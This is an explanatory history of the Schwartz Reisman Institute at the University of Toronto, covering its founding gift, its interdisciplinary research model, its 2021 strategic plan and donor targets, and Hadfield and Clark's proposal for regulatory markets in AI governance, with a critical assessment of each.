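# The Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society: mission, interdisciplinary model and theory of change

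## The founding gift and an institute built across disciplines, 2019 to 2021

The Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society (SRI) is a research institute at the University of Toronto that studies how artificial intelligence (AI) and other powerful technologies affect people, and how societies might steer those technologies. The university created it in 2019 with money from two Canadian business leaders, Gerald Schwartz and Heather Reisman. Most of its researchers are professors who keep their posts in computer science, law, philosophy and other departments. SRI gives them funding, regular meetings and a shared agenda.

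Much of that agenda concerns AI governance, meaning the laws, standards, institutions and practices that direct how people build and use AI. It also includes AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act in line with human goals and values. The two are hard to separate in practice. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Strategic Plan 2021–2024* (2021) gives the example of harmful posts on social media. Users publish millions of posts a day, so laws enforced through private lawsuits or prosecutions cannot keep up. Software can screen posts before they appear, but someone has to decide what counts as hate or misinformation and who may inspect the filter. At present the platforms decide this themselves, largely out of public view. Legislatures, unlike computer scientists, have the authority to settle those questions, but they need computer scientists to build an accurate filter.

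### The gift

On 25 March 2019 the university announced the largest donation in its history, C$100 million from the foundation of Gerald Schwartz and Heather Reisman. Schwartz had founded the private-equity firm Onex, and Reisman the bookselling chain Indigo. According to the University of Toronto's *$100-million gift from Gerald Schwartz and Heather Reisman will power Canadian Innovation* (2019), the money would help construct a 750,000-square-foot complex in downtown Toronto, in two phases. A 12-storey tower would hold SRI, the Vector Institute (a centre for machine-learning research) and space for young companies. A 20-storey tower would follow, with laboratories for regenerative medicine and genetics. The gift would also support the launch of SRI, which was to have a professorship for its director, fellowships, a research fund and an international conference.

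It is unclear how much of the C$100 million was for SRI. The university's announcement did not divide the sum between buildings and institute, and neither did the press reports in Bloomberg's *Billionaire Power Couple Give $75 Million for Canadian AI Push* (the $75 million is the same sum in US dollars) and Basken's *Toronto gets record gift to study artificial intelligence* (2019). SRI also spent its first years without its promised home. The first tower officially opened in May 2024, according to the University of Toronto's *U of T celebrates official opening of the Schwartz Reisman Innovation Campus* (2024). In 2026, an encyclopedia article, *Schwartz Reisman Innovation Campus*, still described the larger tower as planned, although SRI's page about its donors calls the campus complete.

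The people involved wanted somewhat different things. Schwartz talked to Bloomberg about Toronto's pull on companies such as Uber and Google, and Reisman about attracting talent while the United States was becoming less welcoming to foreign academics. Meric Gertler, the university's president, saw in AI "cause for excitement and cause for some concern". By November Reisman was describing SRI as the part that made her especially proud. In the University of Toronto's *U of T donor Heather Reisman walks BNN Bloomberg through her vision* (2019), she spoke of philosophers, lawyers, economists and sociologists mixing with AI scientists, implying influence in both directions. Geoffrey Hinton, the Toronto computer scientist whose work underlies much of modern AI, was more provocative and described influence running mainly from AI to the humanities. According to The Varsity's *U of T receives $100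 million donation for innovation advancement* (2019), he hoped SRI would be "the place where deep learning disrupts the humanities".

The University of Toronto's announcement gave SRI a broad mission to examine and address the ethical and social consequences of new technologies, especially AI, by drawing on the sciences, social sciences and humanities. The mission gave no special place to regulation, which became an emphasis under the first director.

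### Gillian Hadfield and the industrial-era diagnosis

Gillian Hadfield, whose appointment as inaugural director became public in August 2019, has a law degree and a doctorate in economics, both from Stanford. She taught at the University of Southern California for 17 years before returning to Toronto in 2018, where she held posts in law and management. In Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Schwartz Reisman Institute appoints inaugural director* (2019), Hadfield traced part of her vision for SRI to a fellowship at a Stanford centre that brings together scholars from many fields. There she heard an art historian explain that much of medieval masons' knowledge of Gothic building lay in the steps they followed and hardly any of it in drawings, so it was lost when the masters stopped building. Hadfield connected this with her own work on how economies pass on knowledge through practice as well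 as theory. She hoped SRI's researchers would find similar connections and perhaps start new branches of knowledge.

An economist's training also shows in the questions SRI went on to ask. Lawyers and ethicists tend to ask what rules AI should obey. The strategic plan that SRI issued under Hadfield adds a second question, about who would have a reason to invest in the tools for checking compliance. (Her best-known answer, a market of licensed private regulators, belongs to the later history.)

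In its plan, SRI argued that today's legal and regulatory systems date from an economy of mass manufacturing inside nation-states and cannot match the speed, complexity and global reach of AI. According to SRI, these systems leave some harmful uses of AI unchecked and hold back some useful ones. No rule requires developers to build fairness into their algorithms the way car makers must fit seat belts, and nobody licenses machine-learning engineers as governments license civil engineers. Meanwhile, rules on medical data predate mass digitisation and make it hard to pool records. SRI pointed to the COVID-19 pandemic, when slow privacy procedures held up analysis that might have improved treatment.

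The plan illustrates this diagnosis more than it proves it, and the seat-belt comparison fits poorly with the rest because seat-belt rules came from the system that SRI called outdated. Asking why AI has no equivalent suggests that some of the old methods might still work if governments chose to use them. The argument is stronger for things like social media posts, which are too numerous for case-by-case enforcement.

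### Assembling the model

SRI's leaders thought that research on AI and society was less interdisciplinary than it looked. Computer scientists had begun to ask about the effects of their work, but too few people in other fields engaged closely with the technology itself. So they began with a small group. In March 2020, a date given by the University of Toronto (2020), SRI appointed eight professors as research leads, who would set its research direction together with Hadfield. The Schwartz Reisman Institute introduced them as follows:

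| Research lead | Field | Main interest at appointment |
|---|---|---|
| Lisa Austin | Law | Privacy and legal theory |
| David Lie | Computer engineering | Computer security and trusted hardware |
| Peter Loewen | Political science | How politicians and citizens make decisions |
| Sheila McIlraith | Computer science | Sequential decision-making and human-compatible AI |
| Jennifer Nagel | Philosophy | Knowledge, and how people judge who has it |
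| Toniann Pitassi | Computer science | Fairness in AI and computational complexity |
| Denis Walsh | Philosophy | Agency in living things |
| Wendy Wong | Political science | Human rights and global governance |

The strategic plan also lists biology among the leads' fields. No lead came from a biology department, so this presumably refers to Walsh, a philosopher who studies how organisms respond to their conditions. None of the leads was a sociologist, though Reisman had mentioned sociologists.

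The leads then met regularly for several months to explain how each saw the problems of AI and to translate the jargon of their disciplines. This may have been necessary because "fairness" can mean a statistical property of a model's errors to a computer scientist and a duty owed to a particular person to a lawyer, and the two could work together for a long time without noticing the difference. The organisers' own judgement, as reported by SRI, was that the meetings produced a shared language and vision.

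Next SRI appointed its first faculty affiliates, professors who join its research community while employed by a department, and chose them for breadth across disciplines. A weekly seminar gave them a reason to keep meeting, with talks that people from any field could follow. SRI also made work across disciplines central to its criteria for choosing graduate and faculty fellows, which gave younger scholars a financial reason to attempt it, though the sums were small. By 2026 SRI had awarded more than 100 graduate fellowships worth a little over C$1 million in total, or roughly C$10,000 each. By then the seminar had hosted more than 100 talks, and the community had grown to more than 180 researchers in 28 disciplines. These figures measure how many people took part, not whether taking part changed their research.

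The academic conference, Absolutely Interdisciplinary, used a format designed to make that harder. In each session, a leading technical researcher in AI and a scholar from another field discussed a shared question with a moderator. For the first conference, SRI chose three young research areas: computational ethics, cooperative AI (how AI systems might work with one another and with people), and the evolution of collective intelligence in natural and artificial communities. It also included a more established one, fairness in machine learning.

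### Privacy without releasing the data: Austin and Lie

Lisa Austin and David Lie's collaboration shows what the interdisciplinary model can produce at its best, though SRI did not bring them together. They had founded a joint laboratory on privacy and transparency, the IT3 Lab, by the time they spoke at the University of Toronto's *Fall Alumni Networking Lecture & Reception 2018* (2018). They also developed their most detailed joint proposal before becoming research leads.

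*Safe Sharing Sites* (Austin and Lie, 2019) responded to Sidewalk Toronto, a plan by a sister company of Google and a public agency to build a data-driven district on the city's waterfront. The developers proposed to remove identifying details from the data they gathered and then make it open to everyone by default. The paper argued that this was the wrong way to share data. Anyone who holds a released dataset may be able to identify people in it by combining it with other records, and nobody can predict what records or methods will exist in ten years. The known defences make the data less precise and therefore less useful. Perfect anonymity would still leave some problems unsolved, since people can object to being profiled as a group even if nobody knows their names.

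Austin and Lie used the Cambridge Analytica affair as evidence that contracts do not fill the gap. An app developer had collected data on as many as 87 million Facebook users and passed it to a political consultancy, although Facebook's terms forbade this and gave Facebook a right to audit. The UK's privacy regulator fined Facebook £500,000, in part for failing to suitably check apps and developers.

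Their alternative is to move the question to the data and leave the data where it is. Suppose organisation A holds sensitive records and organisation B wants to learn something from them. Both engage an independent "safe sharing site", where A places its records and B sends a program. The program runs inside this controlled environment, and only its results come out. B can write the program without seeing any raw records by working from a description or a blurred copy of the dataset.

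The arrangement gives more accurate answers for the same level of privacy when data is protected by differential privacy, which adds random noise so that results reveal very little about any individual. The more questions people may ask of the data, the more noise it needs. Someone who publishes a dataset does not know how many questions will follow and must add a great deal. The operator of a safe sharing site knows the computation beforehand and can add only as much noise as that computation requires.

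The legal half of the design is a registry that records A's claimed legal authority to share the data, the jurisdiction the data falls under, and who is using it for what purpose. The registry makes A's claim visible to regulators, who could investigate it or query many entries automatically, but does not certify that the claim is valid. Each country's law would determine who may look and who may audit. Austin and Lie tried the idea on online advertising, where loading a web page can broadcast a person's location, browsing details and inferred traits to many companies bidding to show an advertisement. In their version, each bidder submits a bidding program and learns only whether it won and whether its advertisement appeared.

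The two did not say who contributed which part, but it is not hard to guess. Running untrusted code on secret data is a problem from computer security, where Lie had done pioneering work on trusted hardware. It takes a lawyer to know that a regulator needs the claimed authority, jurisdiction and purpose, and that anonymised data still raises questions of legitimacy. Without the disclosure rule, regulators could not see into the secure computing site, and without the site, they would have no technical means of checking what anyone disclosed.

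The article presents a design, and Austin and Lie acknowledged its gaps. A site would not settle whether people had consented. Results can leak personal information if nobody restricts the computations, audits might expose B's trade secrets, and a site holding data from several organisations would make a breach worse. Austin and Lie left implementation details to future work.

The collaboration changed both careers and fed into policy advice. Lie received an appointment in the Faculty of Law, crediting it to the shift in research that followed the founding of the IT3 Lab, and later became director of the Schwartz Reisman Institute. Austin holds a cross-appointment in engineering, according to the University of Toronto's *Austin, Lisa M*. When the Ontario government consulted on privacy law for private companies, Austin and Hadfield urged it to rethink existing legal models because data flows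 had become so complex and opaque, according to the institute's *Improving private sector privacy for Ontarians*.

### Ethics inside computer science courses

Sheila McIlraith took the model into undergraduate teaching. Soon after becoming a research lead, she proposed to Hadfield that Toronto copy Harvard's Embedded EthiCS programme, which places ethics lessons inside ordinary computer science courses. McIlraith led the pilot with Diane Horton, a computer science professor who had taught in the department for 25 years, and philosophers joined the team. The University of Toronto's *Pilot program embeds ethics into U of T undergraduate CS courses* describes how instructors tie each module closely to the week's technical material, so that students meet, say, the trade-off between data privacy and public benefit while learning the relevant methods. McIlraith wanted to teach students "how to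 think, not what to think", and the aim was for every computer science student to encounter several modules before graduating.

The program later became the Embedded Ethics Education Initiative, which now involves thousands of Toronto undergraduates each year, by SRI's count, and is running pilots in other science and engineering subjects. The early evidence that it works is thin. The team announced a long-term study at the outset, but at that point offered only instructors' impressions that students were curious and asked many questions, and that some stayed long after class. Such enthusiasm is a good sign for a course, but it doesn't show whether graduates will spot a problem in a product five years later or be in a position to do anything about it.

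### Why an institute needs a council of deans

All of this depended on people SRI did not employ. A law professor who spends a term learning about machine learning still has to teach at the law school, and the home department normally decides whether a paper written with an engineer counts towards promotion. SRI can offer funding and colleagues, but it needs the deans, who run the faculties, to let their professors take part.

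The university has long had rules for this kind of problem. The University of Toronto's (2015) guidelines for centres outside the departments allow only the most established type to hold a professor's main appointment. The dean in charge of a centre must consult every other dean whose professors take part, and if several faculties are active, their deans may form a committee that the director reports to. The university's *Academic Unit List* (University of Toronto, 2024) does not list SRI among these centres, so the rules may not bind it, but its own arrangement follows similar reasoning.

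The university's president appoints SRI's Council of Deans, which meets twice a year. The council chooses the director and approves the strategy and budget. It began as a steering committee, whose first task in 2019 was to approve Hadfield's appointment. In 2020–21 it had twelve members, including the deans of arts and science, law, engineering, medicine, public health, management, information and social work, as well as the heads of the two suburban campuses. Such a council can help SRI gain access to every faculty. But the deans who approve SRI's budget also have their own faculties to look after, and two meetings a year leave little time for close scrutiny.

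Schwartz and Reisman had no seat on the council, but they set out their expectations of SRI in a gift agreement with numerical targets for publications, grants, scholars and events.

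## The 2021 plan: how research, convening and policy were meant to change AI governance

In June 2021, after long consultation with the Council of Deans and the university's research office, the Schwartz Reisman Institute (SRI) released a strategic plan for 2021–2024. The donors' targets are in an appendix. Most of the plan concerns the purpose of the institute's papers, grants and events. It presents an argument about why societies govern AI badly and four objectives that were meant to help.

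### One remedy for two problems

In its 2021 plan, the Schwartz Reisman Institute (SRI) complained that the world had produced little beyond abstract ethical principles and calls for industry to govern itself. SRI did not think AI developers had restrained themselves, and the principles had generally failed to stop AI systems from violating human values. It did not expect longer statutes to do much better, because legislators who poorly understand a technology write rules that are out of date almost at once.

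SRI organised its work around two questions. The first was how societies can build the technology, laws and institutions that keep AI responsible and in line with human values. The second was how they can stop existing rules from needlessly blocking AI innovation. The plan specifies "beneficial" innovation in one version of the second question but omits the word elsewhere. The word matters because a rule that stops a harmful product also blocks innovation. SRI's examples, such as cancer diagnosis and climate monitoring, suggest that it meant the narrower question.

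A government that tightens privacy law to prevent harm may well obstruct useful research. SRI blamed outdated legal systems for both problems, so it thought better systems could reduce both. Austin and Lie's safe sharing sites, for example, would serve both privacy and research. Other conflicts look harder to remove. SRI warned that facial recognition lets someone track almost anyone from a single photo. A search for a missing child would rely on the same ability, so someone would still have to decide which uses to allow.

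SRI offered little evidence for the diagnosis. The plan's only footnote cites a McKinsey briefing on AI in healthcare, and SRI named no company that had adopted ethical principles and then ignored them. This is normal for a strategic plan, but it meant readers had to accept much of the argument on trust.

### The implied theory of change

A theory of change is an account of the steps by which an organisation's activities are supposed to produce the result it wants. SRI did not use the phrase in its plan, but its objectives and examples imply a chain like this:

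1. Researchers from different disciplines work together on AI.
2. Some of their collaborations grow into new fields of research.
3. The new fields produce new designs for regulation.
4. SRI brings those designs to officials, companies and civil society through convening, which means getting such people to work on a shared question.
5. Governments or companies pilot the designs.
6. AI serves the public better.

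This reconstruction simplifies the plan. SRI expected research and policy work to shape each other, and a good idea can skip a step. For example, Austin and Lie designed safe sharing sites by combining two established fields, privacy law and computer security.

The plan's success also depends on why governments have not regulated AI. SRI observed that many people were calling for AI regulation but few had ideas about how to implement it, and that governments felt ill-equipped to assess the technology. If these are the main obstacles, governments should be willing to adopt good designs. But they may also leave AI unregulated because companies lobby against rules or because voters care more about other issues, and then another design would not help much. SRI recognized part of this problem when it pointed out that public bodies have poor incentives to lobby for the rule changes they need, but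 its plan has no step for a government that understands a design and still declines it.

### Mixed teams and new fields

SRI planned to create the mixed teams through its interdisciplinarity objective. It acknowledged that universities had pursued interdisciplinarity for decades and that many grants already required applicants from several fields. It promised more practical help, including staff who would look for collaborators in other disciplines, workshops on how each discipline frames a problem such as fairness, and support for joint grant applications.

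Karina Vold's career at SRI shows what this can lead to. Vold, a philosopher, was one of four professors who received SRI's first faculty fellowships in 2020, according to the institute's *Inaugural SRI Faculty Fellows build bridges between disciplines*. Vold later became a research lead, and now co-leads a three-year, US$3.6 million project with Ashton Anderson, a computer scientist and fellow research lead, and Louis Tay of Purdue University. According to SRI's *What's Happening*, the project studies how to design AI that supports people's long-term well-being and not only their short-term satisfaction. Vold might have found these collaborators without SRI, but the fellowship came first and the team is the kind SRI wanted.

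The second objective, field-building, was more ambitious. Scholars of technology and society had spent years documenting how machines change culture and inequality, while computer scientists had developed methods to reduce discrimination and protect privacy. SRI promised to support both groups, but it also thought AI raised problems that needed new fields. It proposed research on how human groups make and enforce norms, what responsibility and fairness mean for autonomous systems, and the nature of artificial cognition. It also proposed studying when the public accepts decisions made by algorithms and what human rights require of digital life.

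SRI used its academic conference to start some of these conversations. At the first one, in November 2021, a session on cooperative intelligence paired Sarah Mathew, an anthropologist who studies norms among Turkana herders in Kenya, with Joel Leibo of the AI company DeepMind. The Turkana are relevant because their system of norms is decentralised. Leibo wanted to find the minimal components needed for something like a human system of norms to emerge among artificial agents. In a session on computational ethics, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer and the philosopher Johanna Thoma discussed the ethical problems that AI creates, including in self-driving vehicles. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *New ideas and connections as Absolutely Interdisciplinary takes off*, Hadfield thought a deeper theory of norms was key to AI alignment.

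Leibo returned in 2023 with William Cunningham, a Toronto psychologist and SRI faculty fellow, to present their joint work. They had artificial agents play coordination games to test where in-group bias and coalitions come from, according to the University of Toronto's *Researchers explore shifting AI landscape at Absolutely Interdisciplinary conference*. This is real collaboration between psychology and AI, but it is harder to say how much SRI contributed to the growth of the field. Other organisations were also providing the money and places to publish that a young field needs. The 2021 conference featured two of them, the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds such research, and a new journal, *Collective Intelligence*.

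SRI explained least about how a new field would lead to a new form of regulation, and its plan gave no worked example. Hadfield's own research suggests one way. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Research*, Hadfield and collaborators found that judging whether something violates a norm differs in kind from reasoning about facts alone, and that models decide better when their training data contains explicit value judgments. Suppose a company wants software to enforce its rule against abusive posts. Software trained on people's labels of which posts contain insults might behave quite differently from software trained on their labels of which posts break the rule. A regulator could require companies that automate such decisions to train on judgments about the rule itself.

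### New regulation and neglected uses

The third objective, regulatory innovation, was the main way the plan meant to move research into adoption. SRI listed 14 comparable institutes, including centres at Stanford, Oxford and Berkeley, and believed it differed from them by asking which regulations would encourage investment in tools such as content filters. It also wanted to keep such tools accountable to democratic institutions, even if private firms built them.

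SRI planned for its researchers to design new approaches to AI governance, including trusted computing environments and regulatory markets (Hadfield's idea of using licensed private regulators). It would also encourage start-ups in regulatory technology, such as software that checks automated decision systems for bias. Its policy staff would help governments understand and adopt the results.

The 2021 plan set no separate objective for convening, although it was one of the three parts of SRI's mission. The plan called for an outside advisory committee of industry leaders and subject experts. The 11 members SRI announced included the machine-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Four members worked at least part-time for AI developers. Another member, Marietje Schaake, had sat in the European Parliament, and Clark co-chaired a working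 group at the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, but no member was a serving minister, civil servant or regulator. The committee gave SRI better connections to the companies building AI than to the governments it hoped would adopt new rules.

The fourth objective, AI for social good, concerned who benefits from AI. Private companies build most AI, and markets provide too little of what everyone shares, such as public health or fair courts. SRI therefore wanted to find out what stops governments and charities from using AI and remove those obstacles.

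Its main example was health data. A hospital that wants to pool records with other hospitals has to negotiate a data-sharing agreement, which often takes months or years. Many of these negotiations fail because lawyers on one side worry about breaking privacy law or giving away valuable intellectual property. People working on diabetes, climate change and migration had told SRI about the same problem. SRI argued that during the pandemic it harmed digital contact tracing as well as treatment.

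SRI itself attributed the contact-tracing failure to the lack of a data system that the public understood and trusted, and weaker privacy rules would hardly have created that trust. The example is better read as evidence that governments needed systems like safe sharing sites before the emergency began. SRI did not estimate how much better treatment would have been if the data had flowed freely, so its claim that treatment would have improved is hard to check.

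SRI also thought a lack of suitable regulation was discouraging investment in autonomous vessels that could monitor the climate, and that public bodies lacked the knowledge or money to build AI that assists with legal decisions. It promised to build expertise in poorer countries and among Indigenous and migrant groups, but set no separate measure for this.

### The donors' targets and the published figures

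The gift agreement set these targets, with years counted from SRI's creation in 2019:

| Measure | Starting point or early target | Later target |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 50 a year within three years, at least 10 of the year's publications joining a scientist with a humanities or social science scholar | An increase "to 35 per cent" by year 10 |
| Books | One a year within three years | None |
| Affiliated scholars | 25 | 50 within ten years |
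| Grants and outside funding | C$1 million a year by year 3 | C$1.5 million by year 6, C$2 million by year 10 |
| Conference | 300 registrants a year | 500 by year 5 |
| International speakers | Six a year, average audience of 100 | None |
| Local events | 50 a year, average audience of 50 | None |
| Courses | One new course a year | None |

The 35 per cent goal is ambiguous, because SRI cannot have meant its literal wording, which would cut publications to about a third of their previous number. SRI may have meant an increase *by* 35 per cent, which would take 50 papers to about 68. It may also have meant that joint work between scientists and other scholars should rise to 35 per cent of the total, from the 20 per cent implied by 10 papers in 50. The second target would better measure whether the interdisciplinary model works.

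SRI does not appear to have published an annual report comparing its results with the targets, so any assessment has to rely on scattered figures. The number of researchers is the easiest to find. SRI counted 120 faculty and graduates in spring 2024 and more than 180 researchers by late 2026. If everyone in the 2026 count was an affiliated scholar in the donors' sense, SRI had reached more than twice its ten-year target within five years. But the agreement does not define an affiliated scholar, and the 2024 figure included graduates.

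SRI can also easily reach a large number of affiliates, because it appoints them itself. Four of the ten professors named in SRI's *New cohort of SRI faculty affiliates announced for 2024* already worked with the institute. Three were teachers from the Embedded Ethics Education Initiative, and the fourth, Kristen Bos, was one of the first faculty fellows.

The publication target probably became easy to meet too. In 2026 SRI's researchers had 24 papers and seven position papers at ICML, a machine-learning conference, and 13 papers at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability. That makes 44 from two events, so an annual total above 50 is very likely if most of them fall within SRI's theme. But 50 papers from 180 researchers is fewer than one for every three people. The more interesting number is how many of the papers joined a scientist with a humanities or social science scholar,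 which SRI has not disclosed.

The grant figures are harder to interpret. David Lie leads a C$5.6 million project on safe and secure AI, which two federal bodies are funding over four years, according to the University of Toronto Department of Computer Science's *SRI Director David Lie and CS collaborators awarded $5.6 million*. That is C$1.4 million a year, nearly enough on its own to meet the year 6 target. But the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Research* lists 19 researchers at four universities, only six of them from SRI, and an equal split would give those six about C$440,000 a year in total. The target also counts any money that an affiliated professor wins, whether or not SRI helped. It requires no growth in funding per scholar, since C$1 million among 25 scholars and C$2 million among 50 both come to C$40,000 each.

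The first conference drew more than 270 participants, all online. That is slightly short of 300, but the target counts registrants, and people who register for free online events often don't attend. For 2022, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Absolutely Interdisciplinary 2022 explores new solutions for a changing technological landscape* mentions 30 presenters, and the university reported 23 speakers for 2023. Neither gave an attendance figure, so it is unclear whether SRI came near 500 by 2024.

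The course target is a count of new courses, so it can miss more important work. The ethics initiative, for example, may not add to that count because it is part of existing courses, but SRI expected its modules and related activities to reach 10,000 students across 17 courses in 2024.

### Measuring influence on governance

SRI added four indicators of its own, none with a numerical target. For interdisciplinarity, it would count joint publications and grants each year and compare them with 2018–19, the year before it began work. That baseline is a good idea, but research on AI and society might have grown at Toronto anyway, so separating SRI's contribution from the general trend would require a comparison with other universities.

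SRI planned to measure field-building by counting the new research domains to which Toronto scholars contributed, but the plan is inconsistent about how to count them. The indicator refers to a survey of peers, while the method listed below it is an analysis of the kind of publication and grant data the university collects for world rankings. Experts in a survey could judge whether a field is really new, but a publication database would probably be slow to detect a new field because it sorts papers into existing categories.

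The indicator closest to impact was the number of "Schwartz Reisman-inspired" governance designs that governments, companies or civil society groups had adopted or piloted. SRI used a version of the same count for AI for social good. The count covers uptake outside the university, but a three-month trial at one company would count as much as a national law. A pilot also shows only that someone was willing to try a design, and SRI had no measure of whether the designs made AI safer or fairer.

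SRI planned to find these cases by tracking its own initiatives and media mentions related to governance. Media mentions are a poor guide to influence. An official might use an idea from a private briefing without crediting it, while a newspaper might quote an SRI professor about a law that SRI did nothing to shape. Interviewing the officials who wrote a rule would be slower but much more informative.

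SRI allowed five to seven years for results on new fields and governance. It did not directly explain why, but the work it described would plausibly take that long. Scholars have to find a shared problem and publish on it, start-ups have to build tools that barely exist, and governments have to learn enough to try them. Counted from the plan's release, the five years ended in June 2026 and the seven years end in June 2028.

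The plan ran only to 2024. SRI has since adopted another for 2025–2028, which its *What's Happening* describes as centred on safe AI systems, data integrity and the social effects of technology. SRI therefore chose new priorities before it could judge, on its own timetable, whether the old ones had worked. It does not seem to have published a count of the designs that others have piloted, so its individual projects on regulation and certification are the main evidence of whether the 2021 plan worked.

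## Regulatory markets, certification and standards: the plan in practice, 2020 to 2025

The main idea behind SRI's work on regulation is a market of licensed private regulators, which Gillian Hadfield proposed in a 2017 book, before SRI existed. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) applied the idea to AI. Clark and Hadfield first released the paper in December 2019, a few months after Hadfield became SRI's director. At the time, Jack Clark worked at OpenAI and Hadfield was also affiliated with it. They kept revising the paper, and a law journal published the final version in 2026.

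*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) names two problems that SRI's strategic plan also described. Governments lack the skill to write detailed requirements for AI (the technical deficit), and the companies that have the skill lack the authority to make choices for the public (the democratic deficit). In a regulatory market, the government sets the result it wants, and private regulators compete to find good ways of achieving it.

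### How a regulatory market would work

Self-driving cars are one of Hadfield and Clark's examples. Suppose a government allows at most one serious accident per ten million kilometres driven. It invites companies and non-profits to apply for licences as private regulators, and each applicant must show that its methods would keep cars within the limit. The law then requires every maker of self-driving cars to hire a licensed regulator, but makers can choose which one and switch later.

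The regulators decide how to meet the limit. One might demand the cars' driving data and use machine learning to detect behaviour that tends to lead to accidents. Another might build tools to change the cars' software directly. Their contracts and licences would let them impose requirements and collect fines. The government tracks accidents among each regulator's customers and can suspend or revoke the regulator's licence if those customers crash too often.

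Because all regulators must meet the same limit, they compete on cost and efficiency. A regulator that finds a cheaper way to prevent accidents wins customers, which gives investors a reason to fund better methods. Clark and Hadfield thought public money alone could not fund this work. In 2017 Google's parent company spent US$16.5 billion on research and development, while the US National Science Foundation spent about $6 billion in total. A regulator would gain little from making cars much safer than the limit requires, however, so the government would have to keep tightening the limit as methods improved.

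The model could also work across borders without a treaty. Hadfield and Clark imagined seven regulators that check facial recognition for bias. Three audit the training data, three run statistical tests on the results, and one asks jury-like panels to judge whether the software treats groups fairly. In their example, Canada licenses all seven, Japan rejects the panels, and the United Arab Emirates rejects the training-data audits. A company picks a regulator that gives it access to the countries where it wants to sell. By comparison, governments failed to agree on common rules for medical devices after twenty years of trying.

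### Lenient regulators, capture and outcomes nobody can measure

Companies that have to buy oversight may prefer the regulator that asks the least of them. Hadfield and Clark discussed this risk and two disasters that resemble it. Credit rating agencies failed to warn investors before the 2008 financial crisis, and the US aviation authority relied heavily on Boeing to certify its own 737 MAX, two of which crashed. Hadfield and Clark blamed weak government oversight in both cases. The law shielded the rating agencies from liability, and the aviation authority had too little money to supervise Boeing properly. In a regulatory market, lenient regulators would risk losing their licences, and their competitors would have a reason to expose them.

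This reply is good where harm is frequent and easy to see, but weaker where harm is rare, even for cars. If a regulator's customers drive 20 million kilometres a year and are exactly as safe as the limit requires, they will average two serious accidents a year. By chance, they will have four or more in about one year in seven. A government that revokes licences after four accidents will punish some competent regulators, but waiting for clearer evidence will leave some lenient ones in business.

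Capture is a related problem, in which regulators come to serve the companies they oversee. Private regulators would depend on those companies for their income. Hadfield and Clark also hoped that engineers would leave AI companies to found regulators, and those engineers would bring both expertise and loyalty to their former employers. Hadfield and Clark responded to the risk of capture by arguing that a government could more easily watch five or ten regulators than 1,000 companies, but they conceded that the model cannot help if a government lacks the will to regulate.

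Their reply only partly succeeds, because having few regulators makes them easier to supervise but makes their licences harder to revoke. If one of five regulators lost its licence, perhaps a fifth of the industry would need a new regulator at once, so the government might hesitate to revoke it. Hadfield and Clark's proposals to limit market share and make switching easy would help. They also admitted that an industry of two or three companies could not sustain several competing regulators. This is a serious limitation for regulating the most capable AI models, which only a handful of companies build.

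Nevertheless, Hadfield and Clark's most detailed example concerns those models. The goal is to stop people from using the models to make biological weapons. Because a government cannot wait for attacks to measure results, private regulators would "red-team" each model, meaning they would try to make it give dangerous help. To get a licence, a regulator would have to convince a government expert group that its tests justify high confidence in a model's safety. The group would decide what "high confidence" meant and perhaps develop numerical measures later.

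That might work, but it would remove much of the market's advantage. The expert group could not observe the outcome itself, so it would have to judge the quality of tests, which would require much of the technical skill that governments supposedly lack. Hadfield and Clark accepted that governments would still have to hire experts. For now, this seems the strongest objection to using regulatory markets for catastrophic risks.

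Another of Hadfield's proposals, a national registry of advanced models, could reduce the problem. She, Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly first proposed it in July 2023, when she still led SRI. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) describes how it would work. Developers would confidentially tell the government how large each model is, what data they trained it on, how they tested it and what dangers they know of. Businesses that bought an unregistered model would face penalties, so the government could quickly halt a model's use by suspending its registration. The registry would not set a safety standard, but officials would learn more from it about what they can measure.

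### From promotion to a workshop

SRI promoted regulatory markets from early on. In June 2020 a report by SRI and the university's Munk School (2020) on governing the Toronto region recommended building the capacity to design and test them. That December SRI published *What are regulatory markets?* (Jankovic, 2020), a short introduction for policymakers and business leaders. It was part of a series of AI governance sessions that SRI ran with the Rockefeller Foundation and a Stanford research centre. According to SRI's *Solutions*, these sessions led to several prototypes, including Stanford's AI Audit Challenge. SRI also helped mentor start-ups in responsible AI, in line with the promise in the 2021 plan to encourage regulatory technology.

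On 15 April 2024, SRI brought together 33 experts from across North America to work out how a regulatory market might operate. Hadfield (2025) recalled in *How AI regulation can drive Canada's economic future* that they came from government, large technology companies, businesses that test AI, civil society and universities. The group used design exercises and future scenarios to plan practical steps.

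SRI published the resulting report in 2025. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Can a market-based regulatory framework help govern AI?*, it identified three gaps:

- Governments needed clearer goals for safe AI, more technical expertise and faster procedures for overseeing private regulators.
- The market needed licensing systems, insurance and clear guidance.
- Someone needed to run pilot projects to test the approach and improve the methods for licensing and evaluating regulators.

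The first gap is close to the problem regulatory markets were supposed to solve. If governments lack clear goals and the expertise to judge private regulators, they cannot yet do their part. SRI was more optimistic and wrote that the question was no longer whether the model could work but how to make it work. The workshop could not settle whether the model could work, because participants had come to design a market and had no pilot to learn from.

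SRI's evidence of progress in Canada was modest too. The telecommunications company TELUS had worked with Armilla AI, a Toronto start-up, on an independent evaluation of a customer-service chatbot's performance, robustness, bias and fairness in two languages. But no government had set a required result, and no regulator's licence depended on it. SRI described the companies as applying elements of the model independently, although people from both had served on its certification working group.

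Hadfield had moved to Johns Hopkins University by the time the report came out. In July 2025 she urged Canada to license private regulators and give legal protection to businesses that used them. The clearest progress towards such a system came in California.

### California's SB 813

California State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813 in early 2025. The first version would have let the state's Attorney General approve private bodies to certify AI systems. Certified developers would have gained immunity from civil lawsuits over harm their systems caused, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025).

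This resembled a regulatory market but differed in two ways. Panels of independent experts would write the safety standards, whereas Hadfield and Clark wanted governments to set the outcomes, and developers who did not want legal immunity could ignore the standards. The immunity made lenient certification more dangerous, because people harmed by a badly checked system might have been unable to sue.

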